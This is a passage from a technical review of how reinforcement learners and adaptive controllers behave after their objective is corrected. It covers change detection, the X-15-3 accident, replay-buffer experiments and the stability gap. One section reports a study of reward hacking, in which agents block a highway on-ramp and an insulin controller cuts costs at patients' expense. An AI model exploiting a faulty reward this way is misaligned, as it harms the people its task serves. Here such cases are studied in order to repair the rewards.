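A restarting learner periodically deletes all its estimates and runs a standard algorithm between restarts. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) proves that this method has the same dynamic regret guarantee as the established window and discount methods. The best restart interval again depends on the amount of change, which designers rarely know, so the paper proposes a second learner that chooses among several intervals based on the rewards they yield.

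The remaining approach is to restart only after an alarm. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, do this with a running total called CUSUM. The learner trains until its behavior is stable and then records the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of its reward over a stretch of time. From then on, it updates a total W, which starts at zero, after each reward R:

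W ← min(0, W + R − μ₀ + ησ₀)

The allowance ησ₀ tends to push W back to zero while rewards fluctuate normally, but a lasting drop in reward makes W fall steadily. Once W falls below a threshold, the algorithm registers a change, resets the value estimates, and returns the learning rate and exploration to their starting levels. A second, mirror-image total detects increases in reward.

An alarm also involves a trade-off between fast detection and false alarms. If the learner in the step-size example keeps taking the old action, with η = 0.5 and a threshold of 10, a standard approximation predicts an alarm about 6 rewards after the correction and a false alarm about once every 940 rewards. Halving the threshold cuts the delay to about 3 rewards but raises the false alarm rate to about once every 70 rewards.

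How quickly a change is detected also depends on the learner's policy. Chen and colleagues simulated a warehouse that held at most five items. When average daily demand rose from 2 to 4, the alarm took an average of 175 days under the ordering policy the learner had found best, but 19 days under a policy of keeping the warehouse full, because a nearly empty warehouse cannot sell enough to reveal extra demand. Full stock is expensive when demand is low, so their algorithm switches to it only after W passes a threshold lower than the alarm's. In tests where demand fell, this earned more total reward than waiting for the alarm under the learned policy. These experiments changed demand rather than the objective, but a corrected reward could go unnoticed in the same way if it mainly favored actions the learner had abandoned.

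### When the operator knows the time of the change

When a correction is announced, the learner doesn't have to detect it. Chen and colleagues compare their method with an "oracle" that knows when the change occurs. When the models before and after the change are known, they show that the method's reward falls short of the oracle's by at most roughly the expected detection delay times the largest possible reward. Announcing the correction eliminates this loss from delayed detection, along with false alarms.

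It also makes periodic restarts unnecessary. Take a million rounds, eight actions and one correction that changes some rewards by the full range from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the schedule based on total variation restarts every 20,000 rounds and has regret on the order of 20,000. A single restart at the correction reduces the regret to about 4,000.

A restart can combine the advantages of the two step sizes. If the learner deletes its old estimate and averages only the rewards since the correction, the ranking is wrong 31% of the time after one reward, 19% after three and 1.5% after 19. The error rate keeps falling after that because each new reward moves the average less. The lower step size would again slow relearning at the next correction, unless the operator restarted the learner again.

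A learner that knows the date of every switch must still explore, because the date doesn't reveal which action is now best. The lower bound of √(mKT) therefore applies to it too. If 20 actions each need 19 trials, the learner makes 380 trials, most of them on actions it will reject. However, the bound assumes that trying an action is the only way to learn its new reward. If the operator can recompute rewards from stored records, the learner needs to explore only what the records don't cover.

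### One severe harm in a good average

Most of these bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1. If a collision earns 0 and a perfect trip earns 1, a regret of 4,000 over a million rounds could come from 400,000 slightly late trips that each lose 0.01, or from 4,000 collisions. In both cases the average loss is 0.004 per round, which looks excellent.

A larger penalty on collisions helps the learner avoid them, but regret still equates one collision with some number of late trips. Bounds on expected regret also average over all possible outcomes, so many uneventful runs can mask a small chance of catastrophe. Experimenters avoid both problems when they count safety violations separately. Control engineers can also try to limit the largest error at any moment.

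### High gain in adaptive control

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it operates a machine. In the most studied form, a reference model specifies how the machine should respond to commands, and the controller changes its parameters to reduce the difference between the actual and specified responses. The adaptation gain sets how quickly the parameters change, much as the step size does for an estimate. High gain makes the machine follow the reference model closely soon after something changes.

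Delayed feedback can make the estimate overshoot or become unstable. Suppose every update in the step-size example uses the error from ten updates earlier, and ignore the noise. The estimate stays at 4 for the first ten updates after the correction. The next eleven all respond to the original error of 3, because none of them reflects the adjustments made since the correction. At a step size of 0.1, they lower the estimate to 0.7. It then falls to −0.65 before swinging back and settling at the correct value of 1. At a step size of 0.5, the same eleven updates lower the estimate to −12.5, and the swings that follow grow without limit. With this delay, any step size above about 0.15 is unstable.

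Physical machines have such delays even when the design model omits them. Engineers call behavior that the model leaves out "unmodeled dynamics". Examples include a wing that bends or an actuator that lags behind its command. These effects are usually small for slow movements and large for rapid ones. A high gain produces rapid control signals, so the machine operates in the range where the design model is least accurate.

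*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) presents counterexamples to the stability proofs of the time. Those proofs assumed that designers knew certain facts about the structure of the machine being controlled. In the main counterexample, the controller treated the machine as a simple system with one slow response, but the simulated machine also had a fast, strongly damped oscillation. When the command varied at 16.1 radians per second, the machine's response lagged by half a cycle, so the controller's adjustments reinforced the error and the system became unstable. At 8 radians per second, with a slightly larger command, the system remained stable.

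A small disturbance in the measured output caused a slower failure. With a constant command and a disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but one of the controller's parameters kept drifting until the system became unstable. The controller changes each parameter in proportion to the product of a measured signal and the error. The disturbance enters both, so their product does not average to zero and its effect accumulates. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance makes the failure take four times as long but does not prevent it. A holding time of a few hours may therefore be too short for a corrected learner.

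In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) first concluded that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other control methods. The 1985 version allows their use where a backup controller or another safety net can guarantee stability. In a commentary printed with it, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström traced the drift to commands that carried too little information to determine the parameters. He suggested monitoring the commands and, when they are uninformative, either adding small test signals or switching adaptation off. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, later proved robustness to unmodeled dynamics for one class of machines by confining the parameters to a bounded region. Their proof requires a linear machine whose full state the controller can measure.

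### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. On November 15, 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

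The MH-96 increased its gains until it detected oscillation at frequencies where instability was likely, and then reduced them. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008) that this kept the gains as high as stability seemed to allow. The controller worked well for years, and pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains.

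Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the final flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading, went into a spin, and came out of it into an inverted dive. Seven seconds after the aircraft left the spin, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate like this near maximum gain.

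Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by reducing the effectiveness of one control surface by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted, dived in a spin and developed a limit cycle but, unlike the real one, did not recover from the spin. The researchers then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the maneuver despite the same fault. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. That goes well beyond their evidence, because they tested only one simulated failure and had designed the controller specifically for loss of effectiveness and for control surfaces that reach their limits. Their design also added adaptation to a carefully tuned fixed controller, so the improvement does not come from better adaptation alone.

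Barshi and colleagues assign responsibility more widely. They judge that the electrical fault set off the accident, that the pilot's display could mislead, and that ground control could probably have saved the aircraft by aborting the mission. But they attribute its destruction to the loads from the limit cycle, which they think the pilot would probably have prevented by disengaging the MH-96 before switching to manual control. The reference model stayed the same throughout the flight, whereas a corrected objective would amount to a new one. The crash is therefore evidence about a controller that adapts aggressively in conditions its designers did not foresee, which can also happen after a correction. An adaptive system for NASA's Space Launch System rocket is based partly on the X-15's design, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

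### Fast estimation with filtered action

L1 adaptive control, a method from the 2000s, is meant to separate how fast a controller learns from how abruptly it acts. *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control* (2024) describes its three parts. A predictor uses the current estimates to calculate how the machine should move. An adaptation law uses the prediction error to update those estimates, typically at very high gain. A low-pass filter then removes rapid fluctuations from the resulting adjustment before it reaches the controls.

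Proponents say this combines fast adaptation with robustness. *Improved Robust Adaptive Control of High-order Nonlinear Systems with Guaranteed Performance* (2018) states that the filter decouples adaptation speed from robustness and keeps errors within bounds at every moment, including just after a change. Unlike a bound on average regret, such a guarantee would limit how bad any single moment of the transition could be.

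Critics dispute both the method's robustness and the role of adaptation in it. *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014) makes the second objection in its title and cites a result that the method always converges to PI control and performs no better than it. PI control is a standard fixed rule that responds to the current error and its accumulated total. The intuition behind the objection is that at very high gain, the estimates follow the machine almost instantly, so the fixed filter largely determines how the controller behaves.

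*Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018), which applies the method to power grids, reviews the dispute and mostly agrees with the method's proponents. It rejects the claim that the filter reduces robustness but accepts that very high gains produce equations that control software may solve inaccurately or fail to solve. It argues that the filter weakens the oscillations this can cause.

Even if the proponents are right, a filter that blocks more of the oscillation also delays more of the useful adjustment. A deployed learner could copy the arrangement by updating its value estimates quickly and its policy slowly, but the old behavior would continue while the policy caught up. The guarantees would not transfer automatically, because they rely on a specified model of the desired motion and on limits to how far the real machine departs from it, and designers of a neural network policy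 rarely have either.

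## Experiments that change the reward of a trained agent

Updating an estimate quickly helps only if the agent uses the new estimate in every relevant decision. Once the delivery robot has learned that close passes now reduce its reward, it should also choose quieter streets at the start of its route. Several research groups have studied how agents make this kind of adjustment by training an agent until its behavior settled, changing its reward, and training it further. These experiments are the closest laboratory match to correcting a deployed learner's objective, although all of them ran in simulation.

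### The Local Change Adaptation test

Neuroscientists distinguish a habitual system, which repeats actions that have been rewarded, from a deliberative one, which works out the consequences of each option. Reinforcement learning has a similar division. Model-free methods such as Q-learning store only values or a policy. Model-based methods also learn a model that predicts the next situation and the reward for each action, and use it to plan. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) used ideas from experiments on people and animals to design Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), a test that tells the two kinds of behavior apart in software.

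The agent moves through a space with an end point on each side, T1 and T2. At first, the reward is 4 at T1, 2 at T2, and 0 everywhere else. The researchers then change only the reward at T1, lowering it to 1. A small zone surrounds T1, and an agent that enters it can leave only by finishing at T1.

In the first phase, the agent can start anywhere and trains on the old reward until its behavior settles. In the second phase, the new reward applies, but the agent always starts inside the zone around T1. It can learn that T1 now gives a reward of 1, but it gets no new experience outside that zone. In the third phase, it can start anywhere again and keeps training on the new reward.

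Changing this one number reverses the best route from almost everywhere. The simplest version of the test uses a grid 25 squares long and 4 wide, with a discount factor of 0.97. At that discount, doubling the reward makes up for about 23 extra steps. The agent should therefore walk to T1 under the old rewards and to T2 under the new ones, unless the other is at least 23 steps closer.

During the third phase, the researchers regularly pause learning, start the agent about halfway between the end points, and record the fraction f of attempts that reach T2 in time. The LoCA regret is the sum of (1 − f) × Δ over these checks, where Δ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that misses T2 on every attempt for 10,000 steps and then always reaches it has a regret of 10,000. The table gives the average regret over ten runs in the grid. Sarsa(λ) is a model-free method that passes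 each reward back along the path that led to it.

| Method | Regret when trained on the new reward only | Regret when trained on the old reward first |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Model with full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
| The same, with a tenth of the step size | 78,790 | 0 |
| One-step model with limited planning | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Five-step model with limited planning | 34,510 | 34,770 |

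The model-free methods needed roughly half as much experience as they would have from scratch. The agents with full planning walked to T2 from the start of the third phase. The five-step model gained nothing from its earlier training, because it predicted where the agent would be after five steps of its usual behavior, which was to walk to T1.

The regret leaves out the second phase, in which the agent learns the new reward, so an agent can score zero even if its old behavior persisted through much of that phase. The slow planner also scored zero, because the phase lasted as long as it needed. A deployed learner would still be going to T1 during this time. The score therefore covers only part of the transition period, since it measures how well the agent applies the new reward to the rest of its behavior after learning it.

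Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a model-based system, on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was a near standstill at the bottom. With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Other settings raised MuZero's regret to as much as 6,120. Another model-based system, PlaNet, could not solve the task, so the researchers could not measure how it adapted.

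### Agents that went to neither goal

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) made the test stricter in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They measured the average return from all starting points in every phase, and called an agent adaptive only if it came close to the best possible return during the second phase. They argued that the length of the third phase reveals little about planning, because almost any learner can adapt once it sees the whole space again. But the third phase is more realistic for a deployed learner, since the delivery robot keeps driving through its whole district after a correction. The second phase shows how the learner behaves in places it has not visited since the correction.

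In the grid experiment, the agent moved in a random direction a quarter of the time. Three planners and Sarsa(λ) trained for 100,000 steps on the old reward and 50,000 in each later phase. All four found the best policy in the first and third phases, but only one planner found it in the second. At every step, this planner recalculated the value of a square chosen at random from the whole grid. Another planner recalculated only the value of the agent's current square, and the last used a model that predicted two steps ahead.

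Sarsa(λ) learned none of the correction and showed residual behavior. It kept walking to T1, where it now earned 1 instead of 4. The two planners that failed to adapt learned part of the correction but did worse. They mostly moved back and forth, reached neither end point, and earned 0 most of the time. This erratic behavior served neither the old objective nor the new one.

A short calculation suggests how the second planner got stuck. During the second phase, it lowered the values of the squares inside the zone to about 1, but it never revisited the squares outside, which might still have had values of about 3.5. An agent just outside the zone would then expect about 1 from going in and more than 3 from stepping back. After stepping back, it would again rate the square it had just left as the best and return to it.

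The researchers froze learning while they measured this behavior, so the loop could not end. In a learner that kept updating, each crossing would lower the outdated values by about 3%, and the loop would eventually end. Until then, an operator would see the delivery robot repeatedly approach a crowded street and turn around.

### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which use neural networks to learn their models from images. Each agent had to steer a simulated two-jointed arm to one of two targets. It received a reward at every step that the arm's tip stayed on a target, and each attempt lasted 1,000 steps. DreamerV2 trained for 1 million steps before the change and 500,000 in the second phase, while PlaNet trained for 300,000 and 250,000.

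Each system ran in two versions. One kept its whole replay buffer when the reward changed, and the other emptied the buffer and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. None of the four combinations adapted in the second phase. The versions that kept their buffers also did poorly in the third phase, when they could reach both targets again. DreamerV2 kept going to the old target even with much longer training in that phase.

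In later experiments on the same task, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of the second phase. T1 therefore still looked better than T2, where the reward is 2. Like the delivery robot's estimates, such predictions settle near the average of the stored rewards, which would be 2.5 with equal numbers of old and new records. The average drops below 2 only when more than two thirds of the records from T1 are new, so an agent that never discards a record and visits T1 as often as before has to train for more than twice as long after the correction as before it.

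Emptying the buffer let DreamerV2 learn the correct reward at T1, but made its predictions for the rest of the space badly wrong. The second phase supplied records only from the zone around T1. Because a neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, training on these records overwrote what the network had learned about T2, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A small buffer had the same effect, because new records from the zone soon replaced all the others.

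Between these extremes, an agent can perform well for a while and then get worse. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues saw this in an 8-by-8 grid that the agent observed as an image. With their two largest ordinary buffers, the agent came close to the best return early in the second phase, but its performance then declined. During the early period, the buffer already held many new rewards from T1 and still held records from elsewhere.

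MuZero has a related weakness. Wan and colleagues point out that it stores value estimates in its buffer along with the rewards and later trains on those estimates. During the second phase, the stored estimates for places outside the zone still reflect the old reward. Correcting the buffer of such a learner would therefore require updating the stored value estimates as well as recomputing the stored rewards.

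Only the versions that emptied their buffers used knowledge of when the reward changed, and nobody recomputed the agents' stored rewards. An operator who corrects a written reward function can often recompute the stored rewards, which would replace the stale values and keep the rest of the data. The results apply more directly to rewards that an operator cannot recompute, such as ratings that users gave under an old policy.

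### Forgetting only what has changed

A replay buffer usually deletes its oldest record when it is full, wherever that record came from. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues designed a buffer that limits how many records it keeps from similar situations. When a new record would exceed that limit, the buffer deletes the oldest of the similar records. New visits to T1 therefore replace old records from T1 without deleting those from T2. To judge similarity, the method first trains a network on random movement, so that situations one action apart get similar codes.

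With this buffer, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 nearly reached the best return in the second phase, and DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. The buffer was also much smaller than ordinary ones. On Mountain Car, a simpler model-based agent needed about 30,000 records in it, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed.

The number of visits needed to clear the old rewards from one place depends on that neighborhood's limit, not on the size of the whole buffer. This works well when the correction affects one place, but a penalty for near misses applies wherever there are pedestrians, so the delivery robot would have to clear its old rewards neighborhood by neighborhood. The researchers also note that their tasks were easy to explore and that reaching a target took about 25 actions on average. In harder tasks, random movement might not cover enough of the space to train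 the similarity network, and a robot on a public sidewalk cannot move at random.

Maity and colleagues measured the benefit of such selective forgetting in a simulation of 50 situations with four actions each. For each situation and action, their algorithm chooses how much old data to use, separately for rewards and for movement between situations. When a correction changes only rewards, the learner can therefore still use all its old data about movement. They told the learner when changes could occur, but not which of the 200 rewards and 200 sets of movement probabilities had changed.

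When four of each changed at a time, the average loss over the last 40 periods was 28.2% lower than for a learner that used a single stretch of history for everything. When only one of each changed, it was 65.2% lower. A learner that pooled all its data did worse as the changes accumulated.

The algorithm drops old data only when they clearly conflict with new data, so it is slow to detect small corrections. With the settings from the paper's theory, rewards between −1 and 1, four changes of each kind per period, and 1,000 observations per period, it would typically need at least 240 new observations of an action to detect a shift of 0.5 in that action's reward.

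### Successor features

A learner can also keep the reward separate from everything else it predicts. Wan and colleagues mention features learned in an old environment as one possible route to fast adaptation, and successor features are one version of this idea. The designer describes each step by a list of features φ, such as arrivals, seconds of travel, collisions and near misses, and defines the reward as a weighted sum of them, φ · w. For each action, the learner predicts the discounted total of every feature, assuming that it follows its current policy afterwards:

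ψ(s,a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

A correction changes only the weights w, so the value estimates change immediately. If ψ already predicts one near miss for squeezing past a pedestrian and none for waiting, the penalty of 5 lowers the delivery robot's estimate for squeezing past from 8 to 3, below the 6 for waiting. The robot then waits for the next pedestrian, without the five close calls that Q-learning needed.

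This works only if the new objective is a weighted sum of features that the learner already tracks. The operator added the near-miss penalty because of complaints. If nobody had thought of near misses before then, ψ would contain no prediction for them, and the robot would have to learn one from new experience or suitable records.

The predictions also describe the old policy. Suppose an agent in the LoCA grid has learned successor features ψ for arrivals at T1 and T2. Its old policy leads to T1 from almost every square, so for almost every action ψ predicts an arrival at T1 and none at T2. When the weight for T1 falls from 4 to 1, the values of these actions shrink, but the agent keeps walking to T1 from most squares because ψ still predicts no arrival at T2. Its behavior changes at once only in squares next to the few from which the old policy already went to T2. The change then spreads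 outward as the agent relearns ψ. The five-step model failed for a similar reason.

A designer can reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies and choosing the action with the highest value under any of them. If one of the stored policies goes to T2, the agent can switch immediately. But the operator has to prepare a suitable policy before knowing what the correction will be. A learner with a separate policy network would still have to retrain that network, and confident policies change slowly even when their value estimates are exact.

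### Three ways to carry out the switch

An operator who changes the reward of a learner with a critic also has to decide what to do with the critic, which still predicts the old reward. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, compared three options on a simulated robot arm that learns to open a cabinet:

- A hard switch replaces the reward and leaves the policy and the critic as they are.
- Smoothing uses the old critic's value estimate Φ to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the new reward.
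- A critic reset keeps the policy and starts the critic again from random parameters.

In the main comparison, the reward changed after 50 rounds of training. The final success rate averaged 0.163 with the hard switch and 0.036 with smoothing, over eight runs each. Agents that trained on the second reward from the beginning reached 0.022. Results varied widely between runs. Peak success rates ranged from 0.03 to 0.66 with the hard switch and from 0 to 0.66 with smoothing. The hard switch had the higher peak in only five of the eight matched pairs.

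Smoothing adds a term to the reward that provably does not change which policy is best, but it does change what the learner experiences first. In the LoCA grid, if Φ is the exact old value, the term is zero for a step toward T1, while for a step away it subtracts about 6% of the square's old value. The learner is therefore penalized as soon as it leaves its old route, but finds out that T1 has lost value only when it arrives there. Wu and colleagues also caution that a poorly trained critic adds noisy or outdated estimates to the reward.

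Their appendix compares all three options at three switching times, again with eight runs each. The figures are average final success rates.

| Rounds of training before the switch | Hard switch | Smoothing | Critic reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.120 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 0.078 | 0.127 | 0.147 |

The hard switch did best after 50 rounds and worst after 500 and 1,000. A deployed learner has usually trained for a long time, so the later switches are the better guide, and they favor resetting the critic. Another table in the appendix lists a final success of 0.142 for the reset and 0.163 for the hard switch, but these figures are not comparable, because the first appears to come from the switch after 500 rounds and the second from the switch after 50.

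The reset also made the critic less stable. After 500 rounds, the paper's measure of critic instability peaked at 3.1 with a reset and 0.5 with a hard switch. Wu and colleagues did not record whether this made the arm move more erratically, so the transition could have been worse even though the final result was better.

The reward switch in this experiment was part of a planned curriculum rather than a correction. The first reward gave frequent hints to help an unskilled agent get started, and the second rewarded the task itself. Nothing was wrong with the first reward, and much of what it taught remained useful. A corrected learner has to give up behavior that its old reward encouraged, so a critic trained on that reward may be more harmful than it was here.

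The paper also describes a way to compare candidate rewards. The researchers copied the agent at a saved checkpoint, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and measured all the copies on the same task. An operator could test a correction in the same way before applying it, but a short test can be misleading. With trials of 50 to 400 updates, the researchers found no reliable winner at the first or last of the four checkpoints. At the second, trials of 200 updates or more produced one.

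### Repairing a faulty reward from feedback

In a repair, unlike in a curriculum, the first reward is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the faulty reward and learn a correction term g to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward, collect judgments of whether it behaves better or worse than a reference policy, and fit g to them. The method keeps g close to zero where the faulty reward already ranks two behaviors correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse behavior over raising the reward of the better one.

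The experiments tested the repair method on four simulated tasks known to produce reward hacking. In one, the faulty reward was the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learned to block a highway on-ramp to keep the cars already on the highway moving fast. In another, a system that controlled insulin doses cut the cost of treatment in ways that harmed the patient's health. By the end of training, the repair method matched or outperformed every alternative on all four tasks, with three runs per method. The true reward function generated the judgments, so no human raters took part.

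Several of the alternatives improved and then got worse as they received more judgments. The researchers explain that a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the policy's performance. An operator who corrects an objective in many small steps could therefore set off a series of transitions, some of them large. Even a good repair may not last, since longer training on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse in the insulin task.

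No policy carried over from one round to the next, so the experiments do not show how a reward-hacking policy changes after its reward is repaired. In three of the tasks, each round started from the reference policy. In the fourth, a small grid world in which the agent waters tomatoes, each round started from random parameters, because an agent that started from the reference policy never learned to exploit the faulty reward. Since the starting point affected whether the agent learned to hack the reward in that task, a policy that already exploits a reward might also respond differently to the repair than a fresh one would.

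Restarting from a reference policy, like a rollback, removes the behavior learned under the faulty reward along with everything useful the learner picked up in the same period. The repaired policies eventually outperformed the reference policies on all four tasks, so an operator who restarts a deployed learner this way should expect weaker performance at first. If the delivery robot's reference policy were a slow, cautious driving program, for example, customers would wait longer for parcels while the robot relearned the route.

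## Experiments on temporary collapse and erratic action

Keeping the trained policy does not guarantee a smooth transition either. After the near-miss penalty takes effect, the delivery robot might temporarily get worse at crossing empty streets, where the penalty does not apply. Its network shares parameters across situations, so training near pedestrians also changes its behavior elsewhere. Researchers have measured such side effects in image classifiers, video-game agents and robots. Their experiments added tasks or resumed training on the same task rather than correcting an objective, so the results apply here only to the extent that the same mechanism is at work.

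### The stability gap

Researchers in continual learning train a network on one task after another, and used to test it only after each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested image classifiers after every update. To prevent catastrophic forgetting, they used experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data. Accuracy on the earlier tasks still collapsed as soon as a new task began, and then partly recovered. They named this temporary drop the stability gap.

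One sequence had 20 tasks with five image categories each. At the end, average accuracy over all tasks was 32.9%. But the lowest accuracy on each earlier task during training averaged 0.5%, below the 1% expected from guessing among 100 categories. The steepest fall within ten consecutive updates averaged about 57 percentage points. When accuracy was tested only every 1,000 updates, the average low point measured 3.6%. Testing only at the end of a task can miss a drop entirely, because the network has had time to recover.

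The drop was deeper when the new task differed more from the old ones. In another experiment, each task used the same handwritten digits, rotated by a fixed angle from the previous task. Raising that angle from 10 to 80 degrees reduced final accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, but it reduced the average minimum accuracy on earlier tasks from 94.3% to 69.2%. A large correction could therefore cause a much deeper temporary drop than a small one, even if the final results look similar.

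De Lange and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the gradient into a part that improves the new task and a part that protects the old ones. Just after the switch, the network still does well on its stored examples, so the protective part is close to zero and the first updates serve only the new task. The protective part grows once those updates have worsened performance on the old tasks. Replay therefore preserves old abilities partly by relearning them. Penalties for moving away from the old parameters or outputs have the same weakness, because their gradient is zero until the parameters or outputs change. By the same logic, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy would not restrain the very first updates after a correction if the reference is the policy from just before it.

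A model with only two parameters, x and y, can produce a stability gap. In this example, an old skill requires x = y, with loss ½(x − y)², and a new task requires x = 1, with loss ½(x − 1)². Training starts at x = y = 0, where the old skill is perfect, and reduces the sum of the two losses with a learning rate of 0.1. The first update moves only x. The difference between x and y, which measures the damage to the old skill, grows to 0.29 after eight updates. As y catches up, the difference shrinks, falling below 0.01 after about 98 updates. Training ends near x = y = 1, where both losses are zero, so tests run only at the start and end would show no damage.

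### The path matters as well as the data

In the two-parameter model, the drop occurs even though the training data represent the old skill perfectly. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, found the same in real networks. They compared training on a limited memory of old images with training on all the old data. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. The lowest accuracy covers earlier tasks only, and the final accuracy covers all tasks.

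| Image benchmark | Limited memory: lowest | Limited memory: final | All old data: lowest | All old data: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 83.1 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 33.2 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 12.4 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 32.2 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 8.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 28.1 |

Access to all the old data raised every figure, but the low point remained roughly ten percentage points below the final accuracy. Hess and colleagues conclude that better data or a better objective cannot close the gap alone, because the gap results from the path that training takes through parameter space. They cite earlier work suggesting that a better path usually exists. In the two-parameter model, that path is the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), along which x equals y and the old skill stays perfect.

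Finding such a path in a real network is harder. Hess and colleagues tried gradient projection, which removes from each update the part that would increase the loss on old tasks. In the two-parameter model, this would limit the damage to 0.10, because it removes nothing until the first update has separated x from y. In their experiments, the simpler of two projection methods made almost no difference. The other raised the low point on Rotated MNIST from 83.1% to 84.1% but lowered it on Domain CIFAR-100 from 33.2% to 7.2%.

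The gap does not always appear. Hess and colleagues found no clear gap on the three natural-image benchmarks when networks saw each new image only once. Those runs also used a learning rate ten times lower, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

Much of the damage may be in the network's last layer, which uses internal features to choose a category, rather than in the features themselves. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) trained networks as usual but, in some tests, bypassed this layer and assigned each image to the category whose average features were closest to its own. With five tasks from the CIFAR-100 image collection, the usual output layer lost 54.0% of its earlier accuracy at the low point. The alternative lost 13.9% when the researchers computed the averages from all the training data, and 23.9% when they used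 only a small set of stored images for old categories.

This result may overstate the output layer's role after a correction. Each new task in these experiments added categories, so new outputs competed with the old ones, whereas the delivery robot has the same actions before and after its correction. Łapacz and colleagues also tested only once per pass through the training data, so they could have missed shorter drops.

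Several newer methods change the first updates after a switch. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gradually raises the weight of the new task's examples from zero, which substantially reduced the drop. *STABLE* (2026) presents an optimizer that automatically limits parameter drift more strongly after a switch. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports a smaller gap but no better final performance. A smaller gap would still be useful in a deployed learner, because people depend on its behavior before training has finished.

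Phasing in a correction also slows it down, however. In the two-parameter model, raising the weight of the new loss from 0 to 1 over 100 updates cuts the peak damage by more than half. But after 50 updates, x has covered only about half the distance to its new target, compared with 90% without phasing in. If a delivery robot's near-miss penalty grew slowly, its other skills would be disturbed less, but it would pass too close to people for longer.

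### The same drop in agents that learn from reward

All the experiments above used image classifiers. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) demonstrated the gap in reinforcement learning in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents had to balance a pole on a moving cart. In CartPole, an agent can only push left or right, while in InvertedPendulum it can also choose how hard to push. The researchers trained DQN and a discrete version of SAC on CartPole, and DDPG and standard SAC on InvertedPendulum. DQN chooses actions directly from its value estimates, while the other three also train a separate policy.

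Each agent learned three tasks in turn. The physics, actions and rewards were identical in all three, but each task scrambled the four sensor readings with its own random orthogonal matrix, which preserves distances and angles. The agent received a label identifying the current task. When a new task began, the agent kept practicing all the earlier ones, and every update drew equal amounts of experience from each task. At every switch, the researchers emptied the replay buffers and reset the optimizer, then collected 1,000 steps from each task so far before training resumed.

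The researchers ran each algorithm 50 times, with learning rates tuned on separate runs. For the first 30,000 steps of each task, they tested the agent on all three tasks every 15 steps, averaging 15 attempts per task, and every 250 steps after that. With all four algorithms, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply and substantially after at least one task switch, then recovered partially or completely. The drops also appeared when the researchers kept the buffers and optimizer state, when they reset the exploration settings at each switch, and when they averaged the runs in a way that ignores extreme results.

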